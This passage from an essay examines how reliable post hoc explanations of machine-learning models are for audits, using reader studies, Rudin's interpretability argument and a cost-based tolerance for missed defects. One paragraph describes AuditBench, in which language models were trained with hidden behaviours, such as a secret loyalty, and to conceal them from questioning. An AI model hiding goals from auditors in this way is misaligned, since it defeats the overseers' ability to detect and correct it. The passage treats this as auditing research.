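The surrogates in the bail study left out the features that mattered. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations of image models also leave out important features, and whether they attribute predictions to features that a model does not use. The researchers trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added an irrelevant signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every image of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if this figure was below 10% for every signal.

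They first examined heatmaps, attributions that colour each part of an image by its importance. For images containing the tag, they compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On their scale, scores of 0.5 to 0.7 mean moderate similarity and those above 0.75 high similarity. The table shows the range of scores across four heatmap methods.

| Images | Models that relied on the tag | Models that did not |
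|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

A sound model should have scored close to zero, since it did not use the tag, but its heatmaps often highlighted the tag anyway. For the dog photographs, one method scored 0.76 on the sound model and 0.71 on the flawed one. A reviewer who trusted that method could have stopped the sound model instead of the flawed one.

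A reviewer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it is likely to make the opposite error. On such images, three of the four methods produced heatmaps for flawed models that were only weakly similar to those for sound models, with similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42. The flaw had therefore changed the heatmaps, but they could not highlight a tag that was absent from the images. Most reviewers also have no sound version of the model to compare with. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and the heatmaps did not reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew to look for it.

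Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Only some participants knew that the model might rely on spurious signals. Apart from a control group, everyone saw one of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for how much the output depended on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives median ratings.

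| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations lowered the ratings of flawed models, from 4 to 3 among participants without a warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer who is undecided about a flawed model may still approve it. Only participants who had both the warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the flawed models. Participants who saw influential training images gave every model a 3, so these explanations did not help them tell good models from bad.

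The concept scores also require someone to name the concept first. In the researchers' tests, scores for the concept "tag" revealed reliance on the tag, but scores for ordinary concepts did not differ detectably between flawed and sound models. Concept scores are therefore more useful for checking a suspicion than for finding an unknown problem.

### Clinicians and biased advice

An explanation can reveal a model's flaw and still fail to keep reviewers from being misled. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians used written descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure to judge whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were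 right 73.0% of the time. They then received predictions for six patients, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps as explanations.

| Predictions from | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

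One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and areas outside the lungs. The heatmaps gave clinicians correct evidence that something was wrong with the model, yet some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

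The heatmaps may have helped a little when models were biased, by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval is wide enough that they could have undone more than half of the harm or added to it. The clinicians in the trial also judged patients individually, and each saw only three cases from biased models. An auditor who looked at heatmaps for a hundred elderly patients might notice that the model kept highlighting bones.

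Jabbour suggests that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A heatmap shows where the model found something important but not what it found or why that mattered. One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said heatmaps increased their confidence "because I can see what it saw". Another wanted to know how the AI had reached its answer. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that heatmaps are most misleading when they fit a clinician's expectations, because they can then hide a model's use of irrelevant clues.

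Much of the harm came from the advice itself, since accuracy also fell among clinicians who saw no heatmaps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with mammograms that found a much larger effect of wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience therefore reduced the effect but did not remove it. Real systems may be wrong less often, so these figures do not predict error rates in practice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which also included incorrect AI feedback, qualified radiographers were not significantly more accurate than students, though some of the radiographers may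 have qualified only recently.

### Explanations that helped despite their flaws

Newer reader studies have had mixed results on whether heatmaps help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further increase with the heatmap was not statistically significant.

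Other studies in the review measured how people responded to explanations. In one, researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to see one of three kinds of explanation, and measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction. In another, 97 clinicians rated how understandable and trustworthy heatmaps were. High ratings in such studies show that explanations are plausible, but not that readers made better decisions.

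*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a clearer benefit. Three radiologists reviewed 912 images, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But the overlap between a heatmap and a radiologist's outline of the tumour averaged only 72% of the total area covered by either, and in three to five cases the heatmap missed a tumour or barely highlighted it.

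Some of this improvement may have come from reading the same images a second time, as no comparison group did so without heatmaps. The overlap shows that the highlighted areas were medically sensible, but not that the model relied on them. This may not matter to a radiologist looking for tumours, who can check the highlighted spot on the scan however the model reached its prediction. An auditor who uses the same heatmap to decide whether the model relies on tumours or on scanner marks has no such check, so an unfaithful heatmap could do much more damage.

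### Sources of the errors

The four main cases went wrong in different ways.

| Case | Output disagreement | Wrong features | Reader error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail model | Small, and not the cause | Yes | Partly |
| COMPAS | Possibly, among young defendants | Disputed | Possibly |
| Planted signals | Does not apply | Yes | Partly |
| Biased chest X-ray models | Does not apply | No | Yes |

None of these cases is a proven example of harm from low output agreement. In the bail study, the two misleading explanations disagreed with the model on only 1.8% and 2.7% of defendants, and the students objected to features rather than particular decisions. Output disagreement may have contributed to the COMPAS dispute, if ProPublica's age groups made its regression inaccurate for young defendants and the race variable compensated for the error. Heatmaps do not predict outputs, so they cannot disagree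 with the model in this way.

Of the four cases, only the planted signals clearly involve low-fidelity explanations by a direct test, because the heatmaps highlighted a tag that sound models did not use. The misleading bail explanations omitted race and gender, so they also had low fidelity if judged as claims about which features the model relied on, but they were highly faithful by the usual measure. The COMPAS regression remains in dispute. The heatmaps of the biased chest X-ray model correctly showed that it was using irrelevant features.

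Lakkaraju and Bastani's results do not show that low output agreement is harmless, because they kept fidelity high and similar across their explanations so that differences in trust would come from the features. A direct test of low fidelity would keep the model and its advice the same and change only how faithful the explanation is. Most reader studies do not do this. For example, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to a control group or to one of three formats of advice, including a chain of thought. That design can show which format works best, but not what happens when the reasoning is false.

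*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes closer to testing whether a false explanation changes a decision. Clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the AI's recommended dose, and then saw an explanation of it. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation without telling the clinicians, so that it gave the wrong contribution for each feature. The recommended dose stayed the same, so a change in the clinician's decision at the last step could reveal the influence of the false explanation. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often such an explanation would lead to a wrong dose, but the same design would work for an audit in which reviewers decide whether to approve a model before and after seeing an explanation.

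## The argument that no infidelity is acceptable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of the critics of ProPublica's regression, thinks that nobody should base high-stakes decisions on approximate explanations. In a statement to the US Senate, Rudin called LIME and SHAP "not effective and untrustworthy". She makes her full case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If it succeeds, an auditor has no reason to calculate how much disagreement a decision can bear, because any amount is too much. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

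1. An explanation that is simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere.
2. Wherever the explanation differs from the model, it is false.
3. The reviewer cannot tell where it differs, and so cannot rely on it in any particular case.
4. For high-stakes decisions, there are models that people can read directly and that perform just as well.

It follows that high-stakes decisions should use models that need no separate explanation, such as scorecards or short lists of rules.

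Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time. A tenth of the explanations are then wrong, and since nobody knows which tenth, she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. Her conclusion about the model goes too far, because a reviewer who discards the explanation still has whatever evidence came from testing the model. But the argument doesn't need that conclusion, because a reviewer who cannot trust the explanation has no use for it.

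### Simplicity and error

Rudin supports the first premise by arguing that a perfect explanation would match the model on every input, so people could use it in place of the model. Suppose a lender's network with a million parameters rejects exactly those applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income. That rule would be a perfect explanation, and the lender could apply it instead of the network.

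Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the premise into a theorem. Rao measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$. By this measure the network above is simple despite its size, because a one-line program does the same job. If an explanation $g$ is simpler than the model $f$ by more than a fixed constant $c$, the two must differ on at least one input:

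$$K(g)<K(f)-c\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(x)\neq f(x)\ \text{for some } x$$

The proof is that if $g$ matched $f$ on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ could not be more complex than $g$.

The first premise is therefore true if "simpler" means simpler than the shortest exact description of the model. But a reviewer needs an explanation that is easy to use, which is not quite the same as a short one. Programs that scramble passwords are short, but nobody can predict their output by reading them, while a long list of plain rules may be easy to consult. There is also no general way to calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so an auditor could not normally use the theorem to show that a particular explanation contains errors.

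The theorem guarantees only that an explanation differs from the model on at least one input. A model might follow a simple debt rule for a million applicants, except for 1,000 whom it treats the opposite way, with no pattern. An exact description has to list the exceptions, which takes roughly 11,000 bits, but the debt rule alone matches the model on 99.9% of applicants. As with the errors of the vendor's tree, the effect of these exceptions on a comparison of approval rates depends on which group they fall in, which the theorem doesn't determine.

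Rao also argues that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. The argument depends on a lower bound:

$$\varepsilon_f(k)\geq \min_{x,\;y\neq f(x)} d(f(x),y)$$

Here $\varepsilon_f(k)$ is the smallest worst-case error achievable by any explanation of complexity at most $k$, and $d$ is the distance between two outputs. Rao writes that the error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity grows, but neither the model's complexity nor the explanation's appears on the right-hand side. For a model that approves or rejects, the bound guarantees that the explanation gets at least one decision wrong. For a model that outputs a probability, the bound is practically zero, since there is always another probability almost equal to the right one.

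The three goals conflict if "negligible" means no wrong decision on any possible input, but the bound doesn't show that they conflict if the word means a low error rate among real applicants. No short explanation could accurately describe a model whose decisions followed no pattern, but a useful lending model has learned patterns, and a short explanation may capture most of them.

Rao gives regulators three options: restrict the complexity of models, accept some error, or give up on explanations that people can understand. Rao also recommends requiring an explanation to match the model only on the inputs that matter for its purpose. For a given complexity, the worst-case error of the best explanation for those inputs is never larger than that of the best explanation for all inputs, and it can be smaller.

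### Explanations that claim less

An explanation can cover only some inputs, but the second premise treats it as a complete copy of the model, with an output for every input. The explanation "The model rejects everyone with an income below $5,000" is incomplete if the model also rejects people for other reasons, but it may still be exactly true.

In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) built explanations of this kind for lenders that want to give reasons without revealing their models to competitors. Each model is a set of rules and rejects any applicant who meets every condition of at least one rule. They call an explanation faithful if it contains all the conditions of a rule that the applicant met. It may also contain extra conditions, which narrow the group it describes and so reveal less about the model. The applicant is also warned that there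 may be other reasons for the decision.

Zhong and colleagues tested the explanations by using them alone to decide which applicants in three credit datasets to reject. The table shows what share of the applicants approved by the model would have been rejected this way.

| Dataset | Partial rules | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 0% | 19.78% |
| German credit | 0% | 15.71% |
| Loan approvals | 0% | 3.33% |

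The comparison is somewhat unfair because LIME describes a model near one applicant and is not meant to give conditions that hold for everyone who meets them. The zeros were also certain in advance, because the models consisted of rules and each explanation contained one of those rules. For a neural network, someone would first have to show that the model rejects everybody the rule covers. An auditor can show this for a fixed set of applications by running the model on all of them. An auditor can also show it if the lender has forced the network to be monotone, so that more debt or less income can never help an applicant. One rejection then proves that the model rejects anyone with at least as much debt, no more income and an otherwise identical record.

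Even an exact rule can mislead. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the model rejects everyone with an income below $5,000, and the explanation is "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". The explanation is accurate, since every applicant it covers is rejected. But the model need not use age at all, and a 19-year-old who reads the explanation may decide to wait two years and apply again. Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could split its rule into one for younger and one for older applicants without changing any decision, and the explanation would then match one of the lender's actual rules. This reply shows that the explanation describes the decisions correctly, but not that the decisions depend on age. US credit notices have to name factors that the lender actually considered, so an explanation that includes an unused factor might not meet that requirement.

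Rudin co-wrote this paper, so she evidently accepts incomplete explanations if they are exact. But she objects to leaving out too much. In one of her examples, a heatmap of evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as a heatmap of evidence that it shows a flute. Partial rules can be just as uninformative. Zhong and colleagues mention the extreme case, "people with exactly your credit history all had their loan applications denied". An auditor who receives partial rules should therefore ask how many decisions they cover and whether the model needs every condition in them.

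### Finding the errors

Whether a reviewer can tell where an explanation is wrong depends on their access to the model and on the kind of claim. Suppose an auditor has a model's decisions on 10,000 applications and a surrogate that agrees with 90% of them. The auditor can set aside the 1,000 disagreements and know that the surrogate matches the model on the other 9,000. For behavioural claims about those applications, Rudin's third premise is false.

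The premise is harder to reject for reliance claims, because the auditor also needs to query the model with altered features. When outsiders cannot query the model at all, as with COMPAS, they can find neither kind of error, and the premise holds fully.

Some explanations come with information about their gaps, such as the error terms in an attribution graph or a proven limit on what the unexplained parts of a small network can do. A reviewer can rely on such an explanation where the gaps are small and investigate where they are large.

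### Explanations as idealisations

Some philosophers argue that an explanation can be false in places and still be usable. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) grants that a LIME explanation computes a different function from the model and sometimes gives a different output. He denies that this makes it unlikely to give people significant understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models that contain deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations.

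The usual example is the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. The law treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, although in every real gas they do. At low pressure and high temperature the interactions barely matter, so the law is nearly accurate, and omitting them shows students that they can be ignored under those conditions. Fleisher thinks LIME does something similar when it sets the weight of a minor feature to zero. LIME also concentrates on small changes to an application, which are often the ones an applicant could make.

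Other idealisations leave out important factors. Fleisher describes a model of why vampire bats share food, which assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution, so including them would obscure the benefit of sharing that biologists want to study. Biologists can reasonably leave them out because they have chosen what to ignore, but an auditor looking for an unknown flaw cannot safely do the same, since the factor that the explanation leaves out may be the flaw.

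*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which an explanation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later dropped. This simplification might have been harmless in an estimate of total emissions, but the model's users wanted to know who was responsible.

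One test Sullivan proposes is to remove any combination of the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the decision stays the same. This test resembles the sufficiency measure for lists of reasons but is stricter, because sufficiency removes all the unlisted features at once, and the effects of two of them could cancel out. Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are all at risk of failing as idealisations. Fleisher also concedes that current methods often disagree with one another and that successful uses may be rare. He claims only that nothing in principle prevents them from succeeding.

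Rudin could accept that claim and still reject the comparison with physics. Physicists know under what conditions the gas law fails, and Sullivan agrees that it succeeds mainly because its users know this. Someone reading a LIME explanation of a loan decision usually has no such knowledge. A vendor may also prefer an explanation that hides a problem, a risk that doesn't arise with gases. Rudin's best reply is probably that physicists have to study the gases that exist, while a lender can choose a different model. Idealisation is a good way to understand something complicated that nobody can replace, so the dispute depends on whether a readable model would work well enough.

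### Readable models for structured data

Rudin's evidence for her fourth premise comes mostly from structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests). When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they compared differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

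She also compares COMPAS with a model that predicts rearrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On the Broward County data, this model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using fewer factors leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 answers wrongly, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. A judge who objects to the use of sex or age can see at once that the short model uses both. In the bail study, nearly everyone who saw the model's actual rules rejected it.

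In a 2026 keynote reported by INFORMS (2026), Rudin gave a general reason to expect such results. Many real problems have many different models that predict about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple. This is a reason to search for a simple model but does not guarantee that one exists. In Eshbaugh's experiment on insurance costs, a neural network clearly outperformed linear regression, although another kind of readable model might have closed the gap. Finding a good simple model can also take expert time and difficult computation, which Rudin considers worthwhile when the stakes are high.

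Her policy proposal, which is more modest than the slogan "stop explaining black boxes", would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make companies that introduce black boxes report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The lender in the running example would do well to ask the vendor for these figures first. If a scorecard predicts repayment as well as the network does, the lender can use the scorecard, and it no longer matters that the vendor's tree agrees with the network 98% of the time.

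### Readable language models

In August 2026, Rudin still argued in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026) that people don't need black boxes. But in an interview with Gulan (2026), she called language the toughest frontier for interpretable models and said that researchers don't even have a definition of interpretability for it.

The most developed attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained it on text labelled with over 33,000 concepts, such as sports or a formal tone. Just before the output, the model passes its internal state through a layer that represents these concepts. The logit for each possible word $y$ is then an exact sum:

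$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and the residual $\rho(y)$ is whatever no concept accounts for. Because the sum is exact, a reviewer can check whether the residual decided a particular answer. Suppose the concepts favour "reject" over "approve" by 2, and the residual favours "approve" by 0.5. The total still favours "reject" by 1.5, so the residual did not change the answer. If the concepts had favoured "reject" by only 0.3, the residual would have reversed the answer, and the reviewer would know that the named concepts did not explain it.

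An exact sum doesn't make the labels correct. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The sum would measure the concept's contribution to the output exactly, but a reader who trusted the label would miss the use of gender. The concept layer also holds only 4% of the model's parameters. Most of the rest belong to an ordinary transformer that determines how active each concept is, and the sum doesn't describe how. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the entire model is understandable to humans.

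On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. In smaller experiments, the penalty for adding the concept layer did not grow with scale. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that such a model can match the leading commercial systems. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares four interpretable designs, including one called Steerling, in much smaller models with fewer than 10 million parameters.

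Rudin's fourth premise is therefore plausible for many decisions based on tabular data, but nobody has established it for tasks that need a large language model. Her proposed rule would allow a black box for those tasks, and reviewers would still have to decide how much infidelity to accept in its explanations. A lender can sometimes avoid the problem by using a language model only to extract income and debts from an applicant's documents, and a scorecard to make the decision. Staff can check the extracted figures against the documents, and anyone can read the scorecard.

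## Setting a tolerance from the costs of error

A reviewer can calculate how much infidelity to tolerate in a black box's explanations from how common defective models are, how serious each kind of wrong decision is, and how often an explanation hides a defect. Doctors reason the same way when deciding whether a negative test result is reliable enough to send a patient home.

### The break-even miss rate

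Suppose a reviewer judges many lending models from different vendors and reads one explanation of each. A model is defective if the reviewer would stop it with full knowledge, and sound otherwise. An explanation is clean if nothing in it gives the reviewer a reason to stop the model. The miss rate is the share of defective models that get a clean explanation:

$$m=P(\text{clean}\mid\text{defective})$$

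Let $\pi$ be the share of models that are defective (the prior), and $s$ the share of sound models that get a clean explanation. A false clearance costs $C_{FC}$ and a false alarm costs $C_{FA}$, both compared with the correct decision. If the reviewer approves every model with a clean explanation, the missed defects cost $\pi m C_{FC}$ per model reviewed. If the reviewer stops those models instead, the false alarms cost $(1-\pi)sC_{FA}$. Approval is the cheaper choice only if

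$$m\leq\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot s\cdot\frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FC}}$$

Suppose 10% of models are defective, 90% of sound models get a clean explanation, and approving a defective model is 50 times as bad as stopping a sound one. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are sound, and 810 of those get clean explanations. Stopping those 810 would do as much harm as approving 16.2 defective models, so the reviewer should approve models with clean explanations only if at most 16.2% of the 100 defective models also get them. If approving a defective model is 500 times as bad, the limit is 1.62%.

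The table shows the total cost for the 1,000 models if the reviewer approves every model with a clean explanation and stops the rest. Each figure includes 90 for the sound models that the reviewer stops because their explanations look bad.

| Miss rate | Total cost, false clearance costs 50 | Total cost, false clearance costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90 |
| 1.62% | 171 | 900 |
| 5% | 340 | 2,590 |
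| 16.2% | 900 | 8,190 |
| 30% | 1,590 | 15,090 |

Stopping every model without reading anything would cost 900. A reviewer who acts on the explanations incurs the same cost at the break-even miss rate and a higher cost above it.

The limit changes quickly with the prior and the costs. In this table, sound models still get clean explanations 90% of the time.

| Share of models that are defective | False clearance costs 50 | Costs 500 | Costs 5,000 |
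|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Any miss rate | 17.8% | 1.78% |
| 10% | 16.2% | 1.62% | 0.16% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 0.42% | 0.04% |

In the first cell, defects are so rare that the reviewer would approve every model if there were no explanations. An explanation can therefore help only by giving the reviewer a reason to stop a model, and stopping it for that reason is worthwhile as long as the explanations miss no more than about 80% of defects.

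Explanations that often make sound models look bad also lower the limit. If only half of the sound models got clean explanations, the limit in the main example would fall from 16.2% to 9%, because a clean explanation would be weaker evidence that a model is sound.

### Fidelity and the miss rate

The vendor's 98% agreement score is the share of applications on which one tree matches one model. The miss rate is the share of defective models whose explanations look clean, so the score does not show that the miss rate is 2%, or that it is within the limit of 16.2%.

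Suppose a reviewer examines 100 lending models, each with a tree that agrees with it on 98% of applications. Ten of the models have approval gaps above the 5-point limit. If a special rule causes the gap in each of those ten, and the trees are too simple to include it, all ten trees may show gaps within the limit, which would make the miss rate 100%. If the disagreements instead cancel out within each group, every tree shows the true gap and the miss rate is zero, even though the fidelity score is still 98%.

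A fidelity score can guarantee a low miss rate only when the explanation and the model disagree too rarely to hide the defect, as with the 0.4% limit in the lending audit. No fidelity score can guarantee that a claim about which features the model uses is correct.

The miss rate also depends on who reads the explanation. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study, about 9% of the students who saw the model's actual rules would still have deployed it. If that figure is right (it probably represents a single student), a perfect explanation read by these students could meet a limit of 16.2%, but no explanation could meet 1.62%. A useful estimate of the miss rate therefore has to account for reviewers' decisions as well as what the explanations contain.

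### Planted defects

Past audits are a poor source for the miss rate, because a defect that everyone missed does not appear in the records. Researchers can instead estimate it by building models with known defects, explaining them in the usual way, and counting how many the reviewers approve. They also need to include sound models, since the limit depends on how often those get clean explanations.

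Liu and Yang's clinical models illustrate the calculation, although GPT-6 Astra looked for the planted flaws by querying the models directly. It missed the flaw in 3 of 72 runs (4.2%), which is within the 16.2% limit but above the 1.62% limit. It also raised many false alarms. If a reviewer who acted on its reports would clear only 20% of sound models, the 16.2% limit would fall to 3.6%, and the 4.2% miss rate would exceed it.

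Estimates of this kind depend on which defects the researchers plant. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, and trained them not to reveal the behaviour when asked. An automated investigator found the behaviour more easily in models that learned it from synthetic documents than in those that learned it from demonstrations. Stronger training against revealing the behaviour made it harder to find.

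Suppose an audit misses 2% of defects of the first type and 30% of the second. If real defects are evenly split between the two, the overall miss rate is 16%, just inside the limit of 16.2%. If two thirds are of the second type, it is 20.7%. An auditor who doesn't know the real mix could use the highest miss rate found for any type. Here that is 30%, which would rule out relying on the explanation. Even that rate may be too low, because researchers can plant only the kinds of defect they have thought of.

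Reviewers may also look harder when they know that someone has planted a defect. Airports deal with this by inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary luggage, so that security staff don't know which bags are tests. Model reviewers could likewise receive planted cases among their normal work. Vendors are a harder problem because they may submit whichever explanation best hides a defect, whereas researchers who plant a defect usually explain the model by a standard procedure. The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing and running the procedure, if the vendor gives them enough access.

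### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging every explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. An analyst specifies the possible actions, the unknown fact that the decision depends on, the payoff for each combination of action and fact, and the probabilities. The analyst can then calculate three values.

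The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain from the available information:

$$\Delta=R_X-R_\varnothing$$

Here $R_X$ is the average payoff of an ideal reasoner who knows all the probabilities and sees the features $X$ of each case, and $R_\varnothing$ is the average payoff of the best single action given only the prior. In the main lending example, a reviewer who knows only the prior stops every model, losing 0.9 per model. If the available information identified every defective model, an ideal reviewer would lose nothing, so the theoretical value would be 0.9. Explanations with a 5% miss rate would alone provide 0.56 of that 0.9. At a cost ratio of 500 they would provide nothing, because the reviewer would do better to ignore them.

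The human-complementary value is how much of that gain people do not already achieve without the explanation:

$$\Delta_{\text{compl}}=R_X-R_{A^H}$$

In this formula, $R_{A^H}$ is the average payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees only people's unaided decisions. If auditors already catch nearly every defect by querying the model, an explanation can add little.

The behavioural value of an explanation is the change in people's average payoff when they receive it, which can be negative. Researchers measure this value by showing the explanation to a random half of the participants.

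Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who already has a case's features $X$ and the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$ gains nothing from an explanation $Z$:

$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

An explanation computed from the features and the prediction contains no information that they lack. An ideal reasoner could work out everything that follows from them, but real people can't, so an explanation may help them notice something they would otherwise overlook. Anyone who expects an explanation to help therefore assumes that its readers don't make full use of the information they already have.

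This result applies better to a doctor using one fixed model to judge a patient than to an auditor judging the model itself. A sound model and a defective one can make the same decision about an applicant but have different explanations, so the auditor can learn something from the explanation that they couldn't learn from the application and the decision. This is why the vendor's tree could be informative, but an ideal auditor with the complete model would gain nothing from it, because they could work out the approval gap themselves.

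### Value in experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised their accuracy.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME heatmap of important words | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Heatmap of random words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

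The random heatmap had no connection to the model's reasons, but it helped almost as much as the real one. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because the gain may have another cause, such as people reading more carefully when some words are highlighted.

In a second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. None of the explanations improved accuracy by more than about 1 point, and some slightly reduced it. Guo and colleagues calculated that the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions reflected. Researchers could have predicted this result from a small trial without explanations.

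Their third example is closer to an audit. They trained two language models, one on toxic comments, and asked a reviewer to identify which one it was looking at. The explanations listed between one and five features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate, more readable parts. Three features provided nearly all the information that an ideal reviewer could use. But the simulated reviewer, another language model, improved by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from how the reviewer used the explanation, and a more detailed explanation might not have fixed them. Human reviewers might have done better or worse. Guo and colleagues also gave both kinds of error equal weight, so the result does not show how the reviewer would perform if a false clearance counted 50 times as much.

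Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), as evidence that explanations often fail to help. It covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, not 370 studies as Guo and colleagues say. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. The experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and their results varied widely, so the meta-analysis does not rule out an effect of explanations.

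A newer analysis of experiments with generative AI suggests the opposite. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This comparison was exploratory and has the same weakness, since the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

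Feedback may account for some of the variation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers from the first meta-analysis. In experiments with explanations, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when participants learned whether their decisions had been right, and to underperform it when they did not. Model auditors rarely find out which of their approvals were mistakes, so they are closer to the participants without feedback. Planting defects could give auditors that feedback and also measure their miss rate.

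### Unknown costs and priors

The calculation depends on costs that are hard to establish. A lender can estimate its losses from a delayed model, but there is no agreed way to compare them with the harm to applicants whom a defective model wrongly rejects. The lender also has a reason to choose a low ratio of that harm to its own losses, because a false clearance mainly harms applicants.

Every approval implies some ratio between the harm from a false clearance and the harm from a false alarm, even if the reviewer never states it. Stating the ratio lets other people dispute it. In the main example, a reviewer who approves models after explanations with a miss rate of 10% is acting as if a false clearance does at most 81 times as much harm as a false alarm.

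The reviewer may also need only a rough figure. Suppose a reviewer using one type of explanation misses 10% of defective models and clears 90% of sound ones, while a reviewer using another type misses 2% and clears only 60%. The table gives the total cost for 1,000 models, of which 100 are defective.

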